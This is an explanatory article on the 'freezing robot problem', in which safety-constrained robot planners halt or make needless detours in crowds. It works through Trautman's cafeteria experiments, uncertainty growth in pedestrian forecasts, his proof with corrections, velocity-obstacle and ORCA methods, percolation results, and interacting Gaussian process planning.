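# The freezing robot problem: why safety-constrained robots halt in crowds, and what it means for robots whose plans are checked

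## What is the freezing robot problem?

The freezing robot problem is a failure of motion planning in robots that move among people. For example, two nurses might walk side by side towards a delivery robot in a hospital corridor. They would step apart for it, as they would for a colleague, which would give the robot a workable path. But the robot's planner, the software that chooses its next movement, calculates that every path forward carries too great a risk of collision, so the robot stops or veers off to the wall.

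Robotics researchers Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named the freezing robot problem in 2010. By their definition, it occurs when a robot's surroundings become so complex that its planner judges every way forward to be unsafe, and the robot either stops dead or makes "unnecessary maneuvers". *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) quotes this definition.

The mention of unnecessary manoeuvres extends the problem beyond robots that stand still to those that keep moving but take long, pointless detours. Trautman's doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), shows that such detours can be dangerous as well as slow. In one run in a university cafeteria, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for the people around it. Both behaviors are faults because, according to the thesis, a feasible path typically exists, so the robot gives up progress it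 could have made safely.

The problem persisted fifteen years after it was named. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of navigation robots for blind people, describes planners that stop even when there are navigable paths in front of them and calls this an ongoing challenge.

### How a robot plans its next step

A mobile robot repeats a cycle many times a second. It senses its surroundings, predicts where people are going, tests candidate motions against those predictions, and carries out the first part of the best one.

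As Derajić (2026) describes in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, software first turns raw data from cameras or laser scanners into an estimate of the robot's position and speed, a local map, and the positions and velocities of moving things nearby. A global planner supplies a rough route to the destination, much as a satnav does, without considering how sharply the robot can turn or brake. The local planner converts the next few metres of that route into movement. Because it reacts to people who have only just come into view, it does most of the collision avoidance, and freezing happens at this stage. Some robots add a safety filter, which changes another controller's command as little as possible to meet a safety condition.

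The local planner has to look ahead because a robot can already be unable to avoid an obstacle it hasn't reached. Derajić gives the example of a car that is several metres from a wall but going too fast to stop or steer away. If the obstacle is also moving, a collision can become unavoidable at a greater distance. So the planner predicts each person's path over a *prediction horizon*, the number of seconds it looks ahead, and judges a candidate motion by what would happen within that time.

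Forecasts quickly become outdated, so robots usually use *receding-horizon planning*. The robot plans a stretch ahead, carries out only the first part, then replaces the rest with a new plan based on new observations.

The simplest planner in Trautman's thesis shows the whole cycle with numbers. It drove a robot with a top speed of 0.3 metres per second, about a quarter of a normal walking pace, and replanned roughly ten times a second. On each pass the planner went through four steps:

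1. It predicted where the people around the robot would be in about half a second, which is roughly how long the robot needed to stop from top speed.
2. It drew up candidate speeds between 0 and 0.3 metres per second, in steps of 0.05, all of them straight ahead.
3. It estimated the probability of a collision at each speed and struck out every speed for which that probability exceeded 0.3.
4. It chose the fastest speed left on the list. If none was left, it chose zero.

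This robot makes a new plan about ten times a second, and at top speed it travels three centimetres between plans. A robot that freezes for a minute therefore chooses a speed of zero about six hundred separate times.

The speeds that remain after step 3 make up the *feasible set*, which is the set of actions, or whole paths, that satisfy every safety constraint at that moment. The limit on collision probability is a *hard constraint* here, because the planner rejects any action that breaks it, whatever the action's other merits. The planner may break a *soft constraint* if the benefit of getting where it is going outweighs the penalty.

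How often the feasible set is too small depends heavily on *crowd density*, the number of people per square metre of floor. Trautman describes one person per square metre, or twenty people in a room of four metres by five, as a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd, and almost everyone in his cafeteria study was moving. People who steered the robot by remote control found densities above 0.8 extremely difficult but managed reasonably well below 0.4. Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) tested *Frozone*, a navigation method designed to avoid freezing, in even denser crowds, with more than two people per square metre.

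### An empty list, or a cheap standstill

How a planner freezes depends on how it treats safety. A planner with a hard safety test freezes when its feasible set contains no way forward. In Sathyamoorthy and colleagues' definition, the collision-avoidance software determines that every possible velocity may lead to a collision, and the robot halts or begins to oscillate.

They also give a geometric case. Let Ω be the clearance that the robot must keep from everybody. Several people stand in front of it, each within Ω of the robot and less than 2Ω from the next person. The robot can't pass between any two neighbours without coming closer than Ω to at least one of them. If the clearance is 60 centimetres, for example, two people standing 110 centimetres apart block the way between them, because the middle of the gap is only 55 centimetres from each. A person would apologise and walk through,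 and the others would make room. Without that sort of cooperation, the robot has to back off and look for another route, which usually requires a map of the surroundings that it may not have.

The planner must still send the wheels a command, so it sends the *halt*, a default command of zero velocity. The halt itself may not have passed the test. In Trautman's planner, zero is one of the candidate speeds, and a person walking straight at the robot could push the collision probability at zero speed over the limit too. The planner would still choose zero because it has no alternative.

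Many planners have no pass mark at all. They put a cost on every candidate plan and pick the cheapest, so they always return something. The robot in *NavThinker* (2026), a paper on navigation among people, has four possible actions (forward, turn left, turn right, stop), and its planner looks for the sequence of actions $a$ that minimises

$$c_{\text{task}}(a) + \lambda\, c_{\text{social}}(a, \xi).$$

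Here $c_{\text{task}}$ measures how poorly the plan serves the robot's task, $c_{\text{social}}$ penalises intrusions on people whose future paths are $\xi$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that penalty.

A made-up example shows how such a planner can freeze. Suppose going forward through a group has a task cost of 2 and a social cost of 5, while waiting has a task cost of 6 and no social cost. The total cost is 2 + 5λ for going forward and 6 for waiting, so the robot waits whenever λ is above 0.8. If the group stays put, the costs are the same at each replan and the robot keeps waiting. If the robot could also take a long detour by the wall, with a task cost of 5 and no social cost, it would do that instead, and an onlooker would see the needless evasive manoeuvre described in the 2010 definition.

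Trautman's formal treatment also uses costs. His cost is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions, averaged over the predicted paths of the people. He equates the freezing robot problem with the cost of even the best plan growing without limit as more people enter a fixed space. Standing still is not part of this definition. Presumably, once every path through the crowd has a high cost, the robot's only remaining options are to stay put or skirt the room.

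The difference matters when diagnosing a stuck robot. If the planner uses a hard test, an engineer can log the moment when no action passes. A cost-based planner always returns a valid answer, even when that answer is to stand still, so someone has to notice the freeze by watching the robot or timing it.

Sun and colleagues argue for a wider definition. They say most researchers treat freezing as something that happens only in very dense crowds, when the robot stops completely, whereas related problems begin at much lower densities. One of their examples is a driverless car that creeps across an intersection, which is similar to the needless manoeuvres described in 2010. But they also include the opposite fault, a robot that merges too fast into a stream of pedestrians. "Freezing" describes that fault poorly, and their own name for the wider phenomenon, "human robot pacing mismatch", fits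 better.

### Other ways of getting stuck

Robots among people come to a standstill for other reasons, and from the outside many of these look alike.

A correct stop is the hardest behaviour to tell from freezing. A robot waiting outside a lift while passengers get out has no workable path, so it should wait. A stop counts as freezing only if a workable path existed, and somebody has to establish that by working out what the robot could have done instead, because its speed can't show it. People also often want robots to stop. *Look Further* (2026), on robots in residential buildings, cites a web survey whose participants watched clips of robots that stopped, slowed down, carried on or hurried past. They rated stopping as the most polite and most trusted behaviour, and fast passing as the least. However, they were judging video clips, and a robot that pauses for one person and then moves on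 is different from one that blocks a corridor.

In a deadlock, two machines wait for each other. For example, two warehouse robots meet where their aisles cross, each with instructions to give way, and neither moves. Each has a good path as soon as the other goes. A rule about who goes first ends the deadlock without changing either robot's safety test.

Left-right oscillation in front of a person is harder to classify as freezing. Two strangers in a corridor do this when they step to the same side, correct at the same instant, and meet again on the other side. Trautman describes two robots that could keep this up forever. Both sides are open, and the only problem is that neither party settles on one. Still, *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) counts oscillating between two directions among the unnecessary manoeuvres of a frozen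 robot, and Sathyamoorthy and colleagues treat it in much the same way.

A wavering robot is freezing if its planner has judged every way forward unsafe and it keeps turning in search of an opening. If left and right would both work but the robot and a person keep picking the same side, they have failed to coordinate. One incident with Trautman's robot fell between the two. When a cafeteria patron came up to inspect it, the robot set its forward speed to zero and turned on the spot to find a clear path, but the patron noticed and moved with it to stay in front. It is hard to blame the planner for this behavior, which Trautman calls the "robot dance".

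A robot can also lose its position on the map. Fan and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from freezing, which dense crowds cause by blocking the landmarks that the robot's laser scanner needs. Each problem can make the other worse, because a robot that cannot get through the crowd cannot reach a spot with recognisable corners, and it cannot plan a sensible route to its goal without knowing where it is.

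### What the museum guides left open

Robots were moving among the public well before the problem had a name. In the late 1990s a robot called RHINO guided visitors round the Deutsches Museum in Bonn, and MINERVA followed at the Smithsonian in Washington. Trautman calls both experiments pioneering and singles out their probabilistic methods for mapping and tracking the robot's position. RHINO avoided obstacles using the dynamic window approach, which picks a safe velocity from those the robot can reach in the next moment. Trautman based his simple speed-picking planner on this approach.

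According to Trautman, the prevailing navigation methods forecast each person separately, often as one definite path, and ignored how people and the robot adjust to each other. He also wrote that nobody had run a large experiment on how a robot performs in a dense, natural crowd. His thesis goes on to fill both gaps, so he had some interest in describing them as wide. Still, a successful museum tour does not show that a robot can get through a lunchtime crowd, and Trautman found planners published more than ten years later that still forecast people as if the robot were not there.

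## Why can every action look unsafe, even with perfect prediction?

A planner that forecasts people's movements as if the robot were not there can run out of safe actions in two ways. Its forecasts may be so vague that they cover the whole floor, or they may be exact but leave gaps between people that are too narrow for the robot. Engineers worked on vague forecasts first, since better sensors and better models of walking should make them more precise. Trautman's central claim is that even perfect forecasts of this kind would not keep the robot from freezing.

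### How one person can fill a corridor

Most forecasts of pedestrians start from a simple rule: each person will keep walking at their present speed in their present direction. Planners often apply the rule with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating where something is from noisy measurements. The filter stores an estimate of the person's position and velocity, along with a *covariance*, a matrix that records how large the errors in each are likely to be and how they go together. Each new measurement shrinks the covariance. But a robot looking ahead has no measurements from the future, so in the version that Trautman sets out, the covariance $\Sigma$ changes at each step by

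$$\Sigma_{t+1} = A\,\Sigma_t A^{\top} + F W F^{\top}.$$

The matrix $A$ moves the person's predicted position forward at their current velocity, so any error in velocity becomes an error in position. The last term adds the effect of random accelerations, whose size is $W$. Without measurements to correct the forecast, the position error grows with every step.

Suppose the robot knows exactly where a person is, and its estimate of their velocity has a standard error of 0.3 metres per second in each direction. Ignoring random accelerations for now, the standard error of the predicted position grows by 0.3 metres every second in each direction. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 95% chance that the person will be inside a disc around the predicted position with a radius of about 2.45 times that standard error. The table applies this to a person walking down the middle of a corridor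 five metres wide.

| Seconds ahead | Position error | Radius of the 95% disc | Free floor on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 m | 0.7 m | 1.8 m |
| 2 | 0.6 m | 1.5 m | 1.0 m |
| 3 | 0.9 m | 2.2 m | 0.3 m |
| 4 | 1.2 m | 2.9 m | none |

A robot half a metre wide has room to pass at two seconds but not at three. At four seconds the disc reaches past both walls, so one person blocks the corridor for any planner that keeps out of the disc. Random accelerations make the disc grow faster. If they add 0.2 metres per second of velocity error in the first second, and more after that, the radius at four seconds is about 3.7 metres.

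This is the *uncertainty explosion*. When several people are nearby, the discs overlap, and according to Fan and colleagues, the overly conservative forecasts together block every movement the robot could make.

The disc exaggerates the danger at any particular spot. Suppose the robot and the person are each half a metre wide, so they touch if their centres come within half a metre of each other. At four seconds, the forecast is so spread out that even a robot at the person's most likely position would have only about an 8% chance of contact. Close to the wall, the chance would be about 1.5%. The vague forecast therefore blocks the corridor only if the safety test is also strict. The robot could pass along the wall if its planner accepts a 5% chance of contact at that moment, but not if it accepts only 1%.

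A single person also wouldn't hold the robot up for long. As the two get closer, the robot takes new measurements, and once the meeting point is two seconds ahead instead of four, there is a metre of free floor on each side. In a steady stream of people, somebody else is always four seconds away, so the far end of the plan stays blocked however often the robot replans. Planning less far ahead would help, but a robot has to plan at least as far ahead as it needs to stop. Trautman's slow cafeteria robot could manage with half a second, when the disc in this example has a radius of less than 40 centimetres, but a faster or heavier robot needs longer.

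Researchers have tried to prevent freezing by narrowing the robot's forecasts of where people will walk. Some built more detailed models of how individuals walk, and others capped the predicted uncertainty because the robot would soon replan. Trautman used people's destinations. If a cafeteria patron is heading for the pizza counter, the planner can treat the counter as a measurement of where the path will end, which narrows the forecast along the whole path. He accepts that tighter forecasts work well when the crowd is sparse enough, but not when people leave too little space between each other.

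### Four people abreast

A robot might meet four people walking side by side towards it in a corridor three metres wide. Each person is half a metre across, so together they take up two metres. If they are evenly spaced, the remaining metre is split into five gaps of 20 centimetres: three between neighbours and one at each wall. The robot is half a metre wide, so it can't fit through any of them, even if it predicts everyone's movements perfectly.

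But that corridor has a metre of free floor. If the four moved together against one wall, the whole metre would open up on the other side. Even if the two on the left each moved only 20 centimetres left and the two on the right each moved 20 centimetres right, the middle gap would grow to 60 centimetres and the robot could squeeze through.

Stopping fails the safety test here too, because four people who held their course would walk into the stationary robot. Under this forecast, the robot can avoid contact only by backing away ahead of them or turning into a side room.

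A line like this can occur in a sparse crowd. If there is nobody else in a ten-metre stretch of the corridor, the density is 0.13 people per square metre, far below the 0.4 at which Trautman's human drivers still managed reasonably well. Trautman says that people very commonly walk shoulder to shoulder, and that this arrangement defeats any planner of this kind. In his recording of people solving the same problem, several pedestrians walk down the frame side by side. A projection of their paths made before they notice anyone coming keeps them side by side, but once they see a person walking up towards them, they all adjust their paths and a space opens. He also asks the reader to imagine a room in which everybody plans as the robot does, and the whole crowd tries to move along the wall.

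### The proof, step by step

Trautman turns this into a general argument about his cost $c$, which is path length plus collision penalties. The robot's path is $f^R$, the paths of $n$ people are $f^1, \dots, f^n$, and $z_{1:t}$ is everything the robot has observed so far.

**Step 1: the expected cost.** The robot doesn't know the people's future paths, so it averages the cost over its forecast $p$:

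$$J(f^R \mid z_{1:t}) = \int c(f^R, f^1, \dots, f^n)\; p(f^1, \dots, f^n \mid z_{1:t})\; df.$$

The planner picks the path with the smallest $J$. The robot's path $f^R$ appears in the cost but not in the forecast, so the forecast of the people stays the same whatever the robot plans to do.

**Step 2: perfect knowledge.** Now give the robot the true path of every person, $\bar z^1, \dots, \bar z^n$. All the probability in the forecast sits on that one future, so the integral disappears and the expected cost is just the cost of that future:

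$$J(f^R) = c(f^R, \bar z^1, \dots, \bar z^n).$$

The third step is to add people while the floor area stays the same. Each person takes up some of the free space, and the robot has to find a way through what is left, with everyone else's path already fixed. Trautman concludes that the cost of even the best path must rise without bound as the number of people, $n$, grows.

**Step 4** puts the uncertainty back. A real forecast spreads each person over more of the floor than they will actually occupy. Trautman argues that this can only raise the minimum cost further, so a planner with an uncertain forecast freezes too. The same goes for every robot that replans as it moves, because it has observed people only up to the present and must guess the rest.

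He concludes that better forecasts of individuals can prevent freezing only below some crowd density. In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) go further, stating that bounding the uncertainty cannot prevent freezing.

### Which steps hold

Step 3 needs a correction. If a new person arrives without changing anyone else's path, and no collision penalty is negative, then no path's cost falls, so the minimum cost can't fall either. But it may stay the same. For example, someone who joins the back of a queue in a corner adds nothing to the cost of crossing the middle of the room.

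Whether the cost of the best path can grow without bound depends on how the planner adds up collisions. Suppose a robot has six metres to cross, each metre adds 1 to the cost, and people stand in rows that each block the full width of the room. If the planner adds 10 for every person hit, the best path costs 16 with one row, 56 with five rows, and 10 more for each further row. If the planner adds 10 only once for any trip that includes a collision, the best path never costs more than 16. Even when every collision counts, the cost could become infinite only with an infinite number of people, and a real room holds a finite number. Trautman's cafeteria workspace covered 20 square metres, which is enough for about 90 people half a metre across if they are packed as tightly as possible.

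The proof also assumes that the robot has to reach its goal. Otherwise, under a formula that counts only distance and collisions, a robot in a quiet spot could keep the minimum cost at zero by never moving. So every path in the comparison has to end at the goal, or the planner has to add a penalty for not reaching it.

None of this weakens the practical conclusion much, because freezing doesn't require an infinite cost. A robot will also freeze if every path through the crowd has a higher cost than waiting or going round the edge, or if every path through breaks a hard constraint. The four people in the corridor are enough to cause this.

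Step 4 is wrong as Trautman states it. Suppose a person is about to step into the only doorway. Going through has a cost of 6, a collision adds 10, and waiting for the person to leave brings the total to 12. A robot that predicts this with certainty waits, at a cost of 12. A robot that assigns it a 50% probability goes ahead, because its expected cost is 11 (6 plus half of 10). The uncertain robot has the lower minimum cost, even though it will collide with the person.

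What does hold is a statement about averages. If the forecast gives each possible future its true probability, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{f^R} c(f^R, \bar z)\Big] \;\le\; \min_{f^R}\, \mathbb{E}\big[c(f^R, \bar z)\big].$$

The left side is the average cost for a robot that learns the future before it chooses a path, and the right side is the cost for a robot that has to choose first. In the doorway example, the robot that knows the future has a cost of 12 half the time and 6 the other half, for an average of 9, while the uncertain robot's expected cost is 11. Knowing the future can't raise the average cost, but an uncertain robot can underestimate the cost of a particular hopeless case.

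The main claim still holds after this correction too. Trautman wants to show that good forecasts don't prevent freezing, and Steps 2 and 3 are enough for that. Step 4 only extends the claim to poor forecasts, which nobody was relying on to prevent freezing.

### Perfect prediction of what?

In this argument, a "perfect" prediction is an exact forecast of what people would do if the robot weren't there. In the corridor, that forecast has the four people walking straight on. If the robot kept rolling gently towards them, they would probably part, and the forecast would be wrong.

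A forecaster who also knew how people would respond to each of the robot's possible moves would see the gap. So prediction can still help, but a planner can't find a path that depends on people's reactions if it treats their paths as fixed. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017) makes much the same point when it calls "predict-then-act", the standard name for these planners, an unfortunate misnomer, because the robot's action influences what people do.

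This distinction also limits what one of the thesis's tests can show. Before the cafeteria trials, Trautman ran planners on video of a busy doorway at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. In each of ten runs, a planner was given the start and goal of a real pedestrian who had walked through the crowd, and had to find its own way among the recorded people. The noncooperative planner's path was longer than the pedestrian's in nine of the ten runs, and averaged about 403 pixels, compared with 378 for the pedestrians. It usually went around the outside of the crowd. This wasn't always safer, since in one run the planner passed within 8 pixels of somebody, closer than any two pedestrians came to each other in the recording.

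The results fit the theory, but they don't test the claim about perfect prediction. The planner used its own forecasts, which were far from perfect. The recorded people had also already made room for the real pedestrian, so a planner that knew their exact paths could have used that gap. The test shows that forecasting people one at a time misses openings that people make for each other. The evidence for the claim about perfect prediction is the proof and the corridor geometry.

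Robots can also freeze less often without any cooperation from people, as long as the crowd isn't too dense. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues aimed to reduce freezing in crowds of up to one person per square metre, without assuming that anyone will make way, by steering the robot away from places where people are about to close in. They accept that avoiding freezing entirely is hard beyond a certain density unless people help. Trautman also concludes that there is a threshold, but neither work gives a single density for it.

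### Can the robot just wait?

A robot can safely cross a person's path once that person has gone by, so the floor in step 3 can fill up with people's paths and still be passable. People might step on every tile in a cafeteria during a minute of lunchtime traffic, yet a robot that times its moves well could still get across. It needs each part of its route to be clear when it gets there, and it can wait for people to pass.

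If the people are standing still, the robot gains nothing by waiting. If they are moving and the stream comes to an end, the robot can always get through by waiting, but it is delayed. The remaining case is a stream that doesn't end. Mathematicians have studied a version of it for reasons unrelated to robots.

*Space-time percolation and detection by mobile nodes* (Stauffer, 2011) models sensors scattered at random over an infinite plane, each moving independently at random. A sensor detects anything that comes within a fixed distance $r$. A target starts among them and tries never to be detected. It can move as fast as it likes, and it knows where every sensor will be at every future moment. If the target is a robot, the sensors are people and $r$ is the required clearance, this is Trautman's perfect-knowledge case with no limit on waiting or dodging.

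Stauffer proves that the target has some chance of staying undetected for ever if the density of sensors is below a critical value, but will eventually be detected, whatever it does, if the density is above that value. At high enough densities, knowing the future hardly helps. Apart from logarithmic factors, the chance of staying undetected until time $t$ falls about as fast for a target that knows the future as for one that never moves.

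So waiting doesn't help the robot in a dense crowd that ignores it. This is a stronger version of Trautman's claim because it requires no assumption about how the costs add up and covers every possible strategy.

Below the critical density, the target can escape for ever. Stauffer conjectures, but hasn't proved, that in some range of densities it can do so even though it is surrounded at every moment, because the pocket of free space around it keeps moving and never quite closes. If he is right, a robot surrounded by people at one moment may not be trapped. A planner that looks ahead in time could find a way to stay clear of them that a planner looking only at the present would miss.

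Stauffer's model differs from a real robot in a crowd in several ways. Its sensors, unlike people, can pass through each other, and its target has no speed limit. *How can a clairvoyant particle escape the exclusion process?* (2016) changes both assumptions by keeping walkers from occupying the same place and limiting the target's speed, and the target may still escape for ever. The tasks differ even more. A delivery robot needs to stay clear for only a minute or two, which makes its job easier, but it also has to reach a destination, while Stauffer's target just has to survive. His theorem doesn't give a critical density in people per square metre, so an engineer can't use it to judge whether a particular cafeteria is too crowded.

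*Mobile Geometric Graphs* (2010) shows that if a target doesn't know how the sensors will move, its best way to avoid them in the long run is to stay still. This gives some support for halting by default among people who move at random and ignore the robot, but people in a corridor do neither.

### Running out of velocities

Many planners choose a velocity for the next moment instead of searching over whole paths. For these planners, the freezing robot problem can be drawn on paper.

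Every velocity the robot could choose can be drawn as a point, with its direction from the centre showing the direction of travel and its distance from the centre showing the speed. These points fill a circle whose radius is the robot's top speed, and the point at the centre is a halt. If a person holds their present velocity, the robot velocities that would lead to a collision with them within the next few seconds form a cone with its tip cut off, which roboticists call a *velocity obstacle*. The robot can choose any velocity inside the circle that lies outside every person's cone.

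The cones are easier to find if we treat the robot as a point and add its radius to each person's radius. The four people in the corridor are each half a metre across, and their centres are 70 centimetres apart. With a robot of the same size, each person becomes a disc one metre across. Neighbouring discs overlap and the outer two reach the walls, so the four cones merge and cover every velocity that would take the robot forwards between the people.

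The cones can rule out stopping as well. Suppose four people walk towards a robot from in front, behind, left and right, each starting two metres away, centre to centre, and moving at 0.9 metres per second. They and the robot are half a metre wide, and the planner looks two seconds ahead. If the robot stands still, all four reach it in about 1.7 seconds. If its top speed is 0.3 metres per second, as in Trautman's cafeteria, every velocity it can reach lies in somebody's cone. With a top speed of half a metre per second, it could escape diagonally. The forecast also has the four people walking into each other, which is unrealistic because it leaves out the adjustments that everyone makes to avoid collisions.

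*Reciprocal velocity obstacles*, a method that Jur van den Berg and colleagues developed for groups of robots, builds in some adjustment: each robot assumes that the other will share the work of avoiding a collision. Their later method, *optimal reciprocal collision avoidance* or ORCA, makes the calculation simpler by replacing each cone with a straight line. It works in four steps:

1. For each neighbour, find the smallest change in the two parties' relative velocity that would prevent a collision within the time limit.
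2. Give the robot half of that change and leave the other half to the neighbour.
3. Draw a straight line across the sheet of velocities at the point the robot's half of the change would bring it to, at right angles to the change. Rule out everything on the near side.
4. From the velocities that remain, choose the one closest to the velocity the robot would prefer.

In symbols, if the robot's current velocity is $v$, the smallest change is $w$, and $n$ is an arrow of length one in the direction of $w$, the robot may choose a velocity $u$ only if

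$$\big(u - (v + \tfrac{1}{2}w)\big)\cdot n \;\ge\; 0.$$

Each neighbour therefore rules out a half-plane of velocities. The remaining velocities form a convex region with straight edges, except where the speed limit curves it, so a computer can search it very quickly. But two people can be enough to rule out every velocity.

If we remove the people on the left and right from the last example and start the robot at rest, the person in front approaches it at 0.9 metres per second. The edges of their bodies are 1.5 metres apart, so the closing speed has to drop to 0.75 metres per second to delay contact until the two-second limit. That is a reduction of at least 0.15 metres per second, and the robot's share is half, so it has to back away from the person in front at 7.5 centimetres per second or more. By the same reasoning, it has to move away from the person behind at least as fast. It can't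 do both, so the feasible set is empty and ORCA falls back on a looser rule.

Yet the robot could escape by moving sideways at 25 centimetres per second, which would clear both people by about 3.5 centimetres even if neither of them made room for it. That velocity lies outside both cones, but ORCA rules it out because the straight line it draws at the nearest edge of a cone also excludes many safe velocities beside the cone. A robot can therefore freeze in the same crowd for three separate reasons: its forecast is too vague, it expects no help from people, or its safety test rejects safe velocities. A more exact safety test would help only with the last.

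The behavior of velocity-obstacle planners in real crowds is less well documented than Trautman and Patel suggest. They write that Trautman's thesis investigated these planners theoretically and experimentally and found that the planners suffer from the freezing robot problem. But the section they cite is titled "Description of Untested Navigation Algorithms". In it, Trautman argues that planners using velocity obstacles with uncertain forecasts should share the faults of the noncooperative planner he did test, because they are a special case of it.

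Trautman tried reciprocal velocity obstacles in the cafeteria at some length, but gave up before any formal trial. The robot behaved erratically rather than freezing, and sometimes it didn't seem to respond at all to a single person walking straight at it. The tracking data were noisy, and smoothing them with a Kalman filter didn't help. He also blames the method's assumption that everyone chooses velocities by the same fixed rule. That assumption holds among robots running the same program, where the method is guaranteed to avoid collisions, but the people in the cafeteria weren't following a shared rule.

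## Does it help to expect people to make way?

To use the gaps that people open for each other, a planner has to forecast how they will react to the robot. Trautman considered two ways of doing this, rejected one as dangerous, and built the other into a robot. In tests at lunchtime in a university cafeteria, this planner needed far fewer emergency stops than one that expected no cooperation. This is probably the best-known evidence that expecting people to make way helps, although the advantage looks smaller once we account for how crowded each planner's runs were.

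### Three ways to forecast a crowd

A noncooperative planner uses the forecast $p(f \mid z_{1:t})$, where $f$ stands for the paths of all the people and $z_{1:t}$ for the robot's observations so far. The forecast leaves out the robot's own path, $f^R$, so the robot has to plan its path around everyone else's.

The forecast could instead depend on the robot's path. It would then be the *conditional density* $p(f \mid z_{1:t}, f^R)$, which gives the probability of each set of human paths once the robot's path is fixed. Trautman takes this density to encode the idea that everybody will give way to the robot. He objects that a planner using it would plan as if the robot could control the crowd, which would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

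He prefers a *joint density*, $p(f^R, f \mid z_{1:t})$, which gives a probability to each combination of robot path and human paths. In this model, the robot is one more member of the crowd, and neither the robot nor the people have priority.

Suppose a robot and a woman are heading towards each other in a corridor, and each can go straight on or step aside. Judged separately, the robot has a 70% chance of going straight, because that is the direct way to its goal, and the woman an 80% chance. A joint forecast multiplies the two probabilities for each combination of moves, then reduces the result if that combination brings the two close together. Say it multiplies the result by 0.01 if both go straight, 0.9 if only one steps aside, and 1 if both do.

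| Robot | Woman | Score |
|---|---|---|
| straight | straight | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.006 |
| straight | aside | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.126 |
| aside | straight | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.216 |
| aside | aside | 0.3 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.060 |

The best combination is for the robot to step aside. If the woman begins to veer, and her chance of going straight drops to 50%, the best combination is for the robot to go straight, which scores 0.315. A planner that always expected her to yield would have gone straight in both cases.

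The objection to conditional densities is too broad, though, because "everybody yields" is only one such density. Another could assign a 60% chance that a person steps aside when a robot keeps coming, and a planner using that would be fairly careful. Every joint density also contains a conditional one. In the first version of the example, if the robot goes straight, the chance that the woman steps aside is 0.126 out of 0.132, or about 96%. Judged on her own, she had a 20% chance of stepping aside. The increase comes entirely from the mark-down for closeness, which nobody has checked against how people behave.

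So the joint model also includes a very compliant crowd. The way the robot picks a plan restrains it, because the combination of movements has to be likely as a whole, including the woman's part, and she was unlikely to step aside to begin with.

### The interacting Gaussian process

Trautman calls his joint model an *interacting Gaussian process*. An ordinary Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, so it can describe all the paths a person might take. It has a mean curve and a *kernel*, a function that sets how strongly a person's positions at two different moments are correlated. Trautman's kernel has separate parts for walking in straight lines, gentle curves and measurement noise, and he fitted its settings to recorded paths.

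The robot and each person get separate processes. The robot's process includes its destination, with a tolerance that depends on the job. He suggests about half a metre for delivering plates across a cafeteria, and much less for putting a rivet in an aircraft wing.

The model then multiplies the separate forecasts together, along with an *interaction potential* $\psi$:

$$p(f^R, f \mid z_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{Z}\;\psi(f^R, f)\;p(f^R \mid z_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(f^i \mid z_{1:t}).$$

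The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The potential is itself a product, with one factor for every pair (robot and person, or person and person) at every time step:

$$1 - a\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two, $a$ sets how strongly they repel each other, and $h$ sets how far the repulsion reaches. In the thesis $a$ lies between 0.9 and 0.99, and $h$ is the closest that two walking pedestrians came to each other. With $a = 0.99$ and $h$ = 0.5 metres, the factor for one pair at one time step is:

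| Distance between centres | Factor |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.01 |
| 0.25 m | 0.13 |
| 0.5 m | 0.40 |
| 1 m | 0.87 |
| 2 m | 1.00 |

A future therefore keeps about an eighth of its probability if two people come within 25 centimetres of each other, and nearly all of it if they pass two metres apart.

Because the factors multiply over time, a long encounter at a moderate distance also reduces the probability a lot. Fourteen steps at one metre reduce it about as much as a single step at 25 centimetres. Halving the program's time step gives the same encounter twice as many factors, which roughly squares the penalty.

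Friends who walk together are a harder problem. The four people abreast in the corridor were 70 centimetres apart, centre to centre. The factor at that distance is about 0.63, and multiplying it over 30 time steps gives less than one in a million. The model will therefore tend to predict that friends drift apart even without a robot nearby, and a robot relying on that forecast could head for a gap that never opens.

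Trautman criticised his own potential in 2017, calling it "statistically inappropriate and unnecessary". The forecast for each person already shows how willing they are to move, since a wider spread of possible paths means they are more flexible. A fixed potential imposes the same avoidance habits on everyone. He argued that the potential should rule out actual collisions and leave everything else to the individual forecasts. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) describes the potential as hand-crafted and proposes learning a joint model instead.

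### How the forecast becomes a plan

The planner doesn't need a separate step for choosing a route. It looks for the most probable combination of paths,

$$(f^R, f)^* = \arg\max_{f^R,\, f}\; p(f^R, f \mid z_{1:t}),$$

and takes the robot's part of that combination as its plan, repeating the search after each step. In other words, the planner predicts what a member of the crowd with the robot's destination would do, and the robot does it.

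No formula gives the best combination directly, so the program samples:

1. It draws a random path for the robot and for each person from their separate forecasts.
2. It calculates the potential for that set of paths and uses the result as the set's weight. A set in which two paths nearly touch gets very little weight.
3. It repeats this many times and estimates the most probable combination from the weighted sets.

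The robot had to replan about ten times a second, so Trautman limited the calculation to the five people most likely to collide with it.

Even with five people, the number of possible combinations is enormous. Trautman later estimated that covering them properly over 30 time steps would take about $10^{90}$ samples, whereas the cafeteria system drew 10,000 from each of 60 Gaussian processes. This comparison makes the search sound worse than it was, because the system sampled from forecasts of what people were likely to do, and most of the $10^{90}$ combinations are absurd. Trautman was also arguing for a replacement method when he made the estimate. Still, the program could miss a rare but dangerous combination.

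Choosing the single most probable future has another drawback. Suppose a plan works in the most likely future, which has a 40% chance, but goes badly in several less likely ones that together have a 60% chance. The formula still picks that plan. A planner that averaged each plan's results over all the futures might not.

### When somebody doesn't move

A person may not see the robot, or may not want to move for it. Trautman answers that observations eventually outweigh the model's expectation of cooperation. If the person keeps coming as the robot gets closer, the forecast shifts towards the person continuing, and the robot goes round them.

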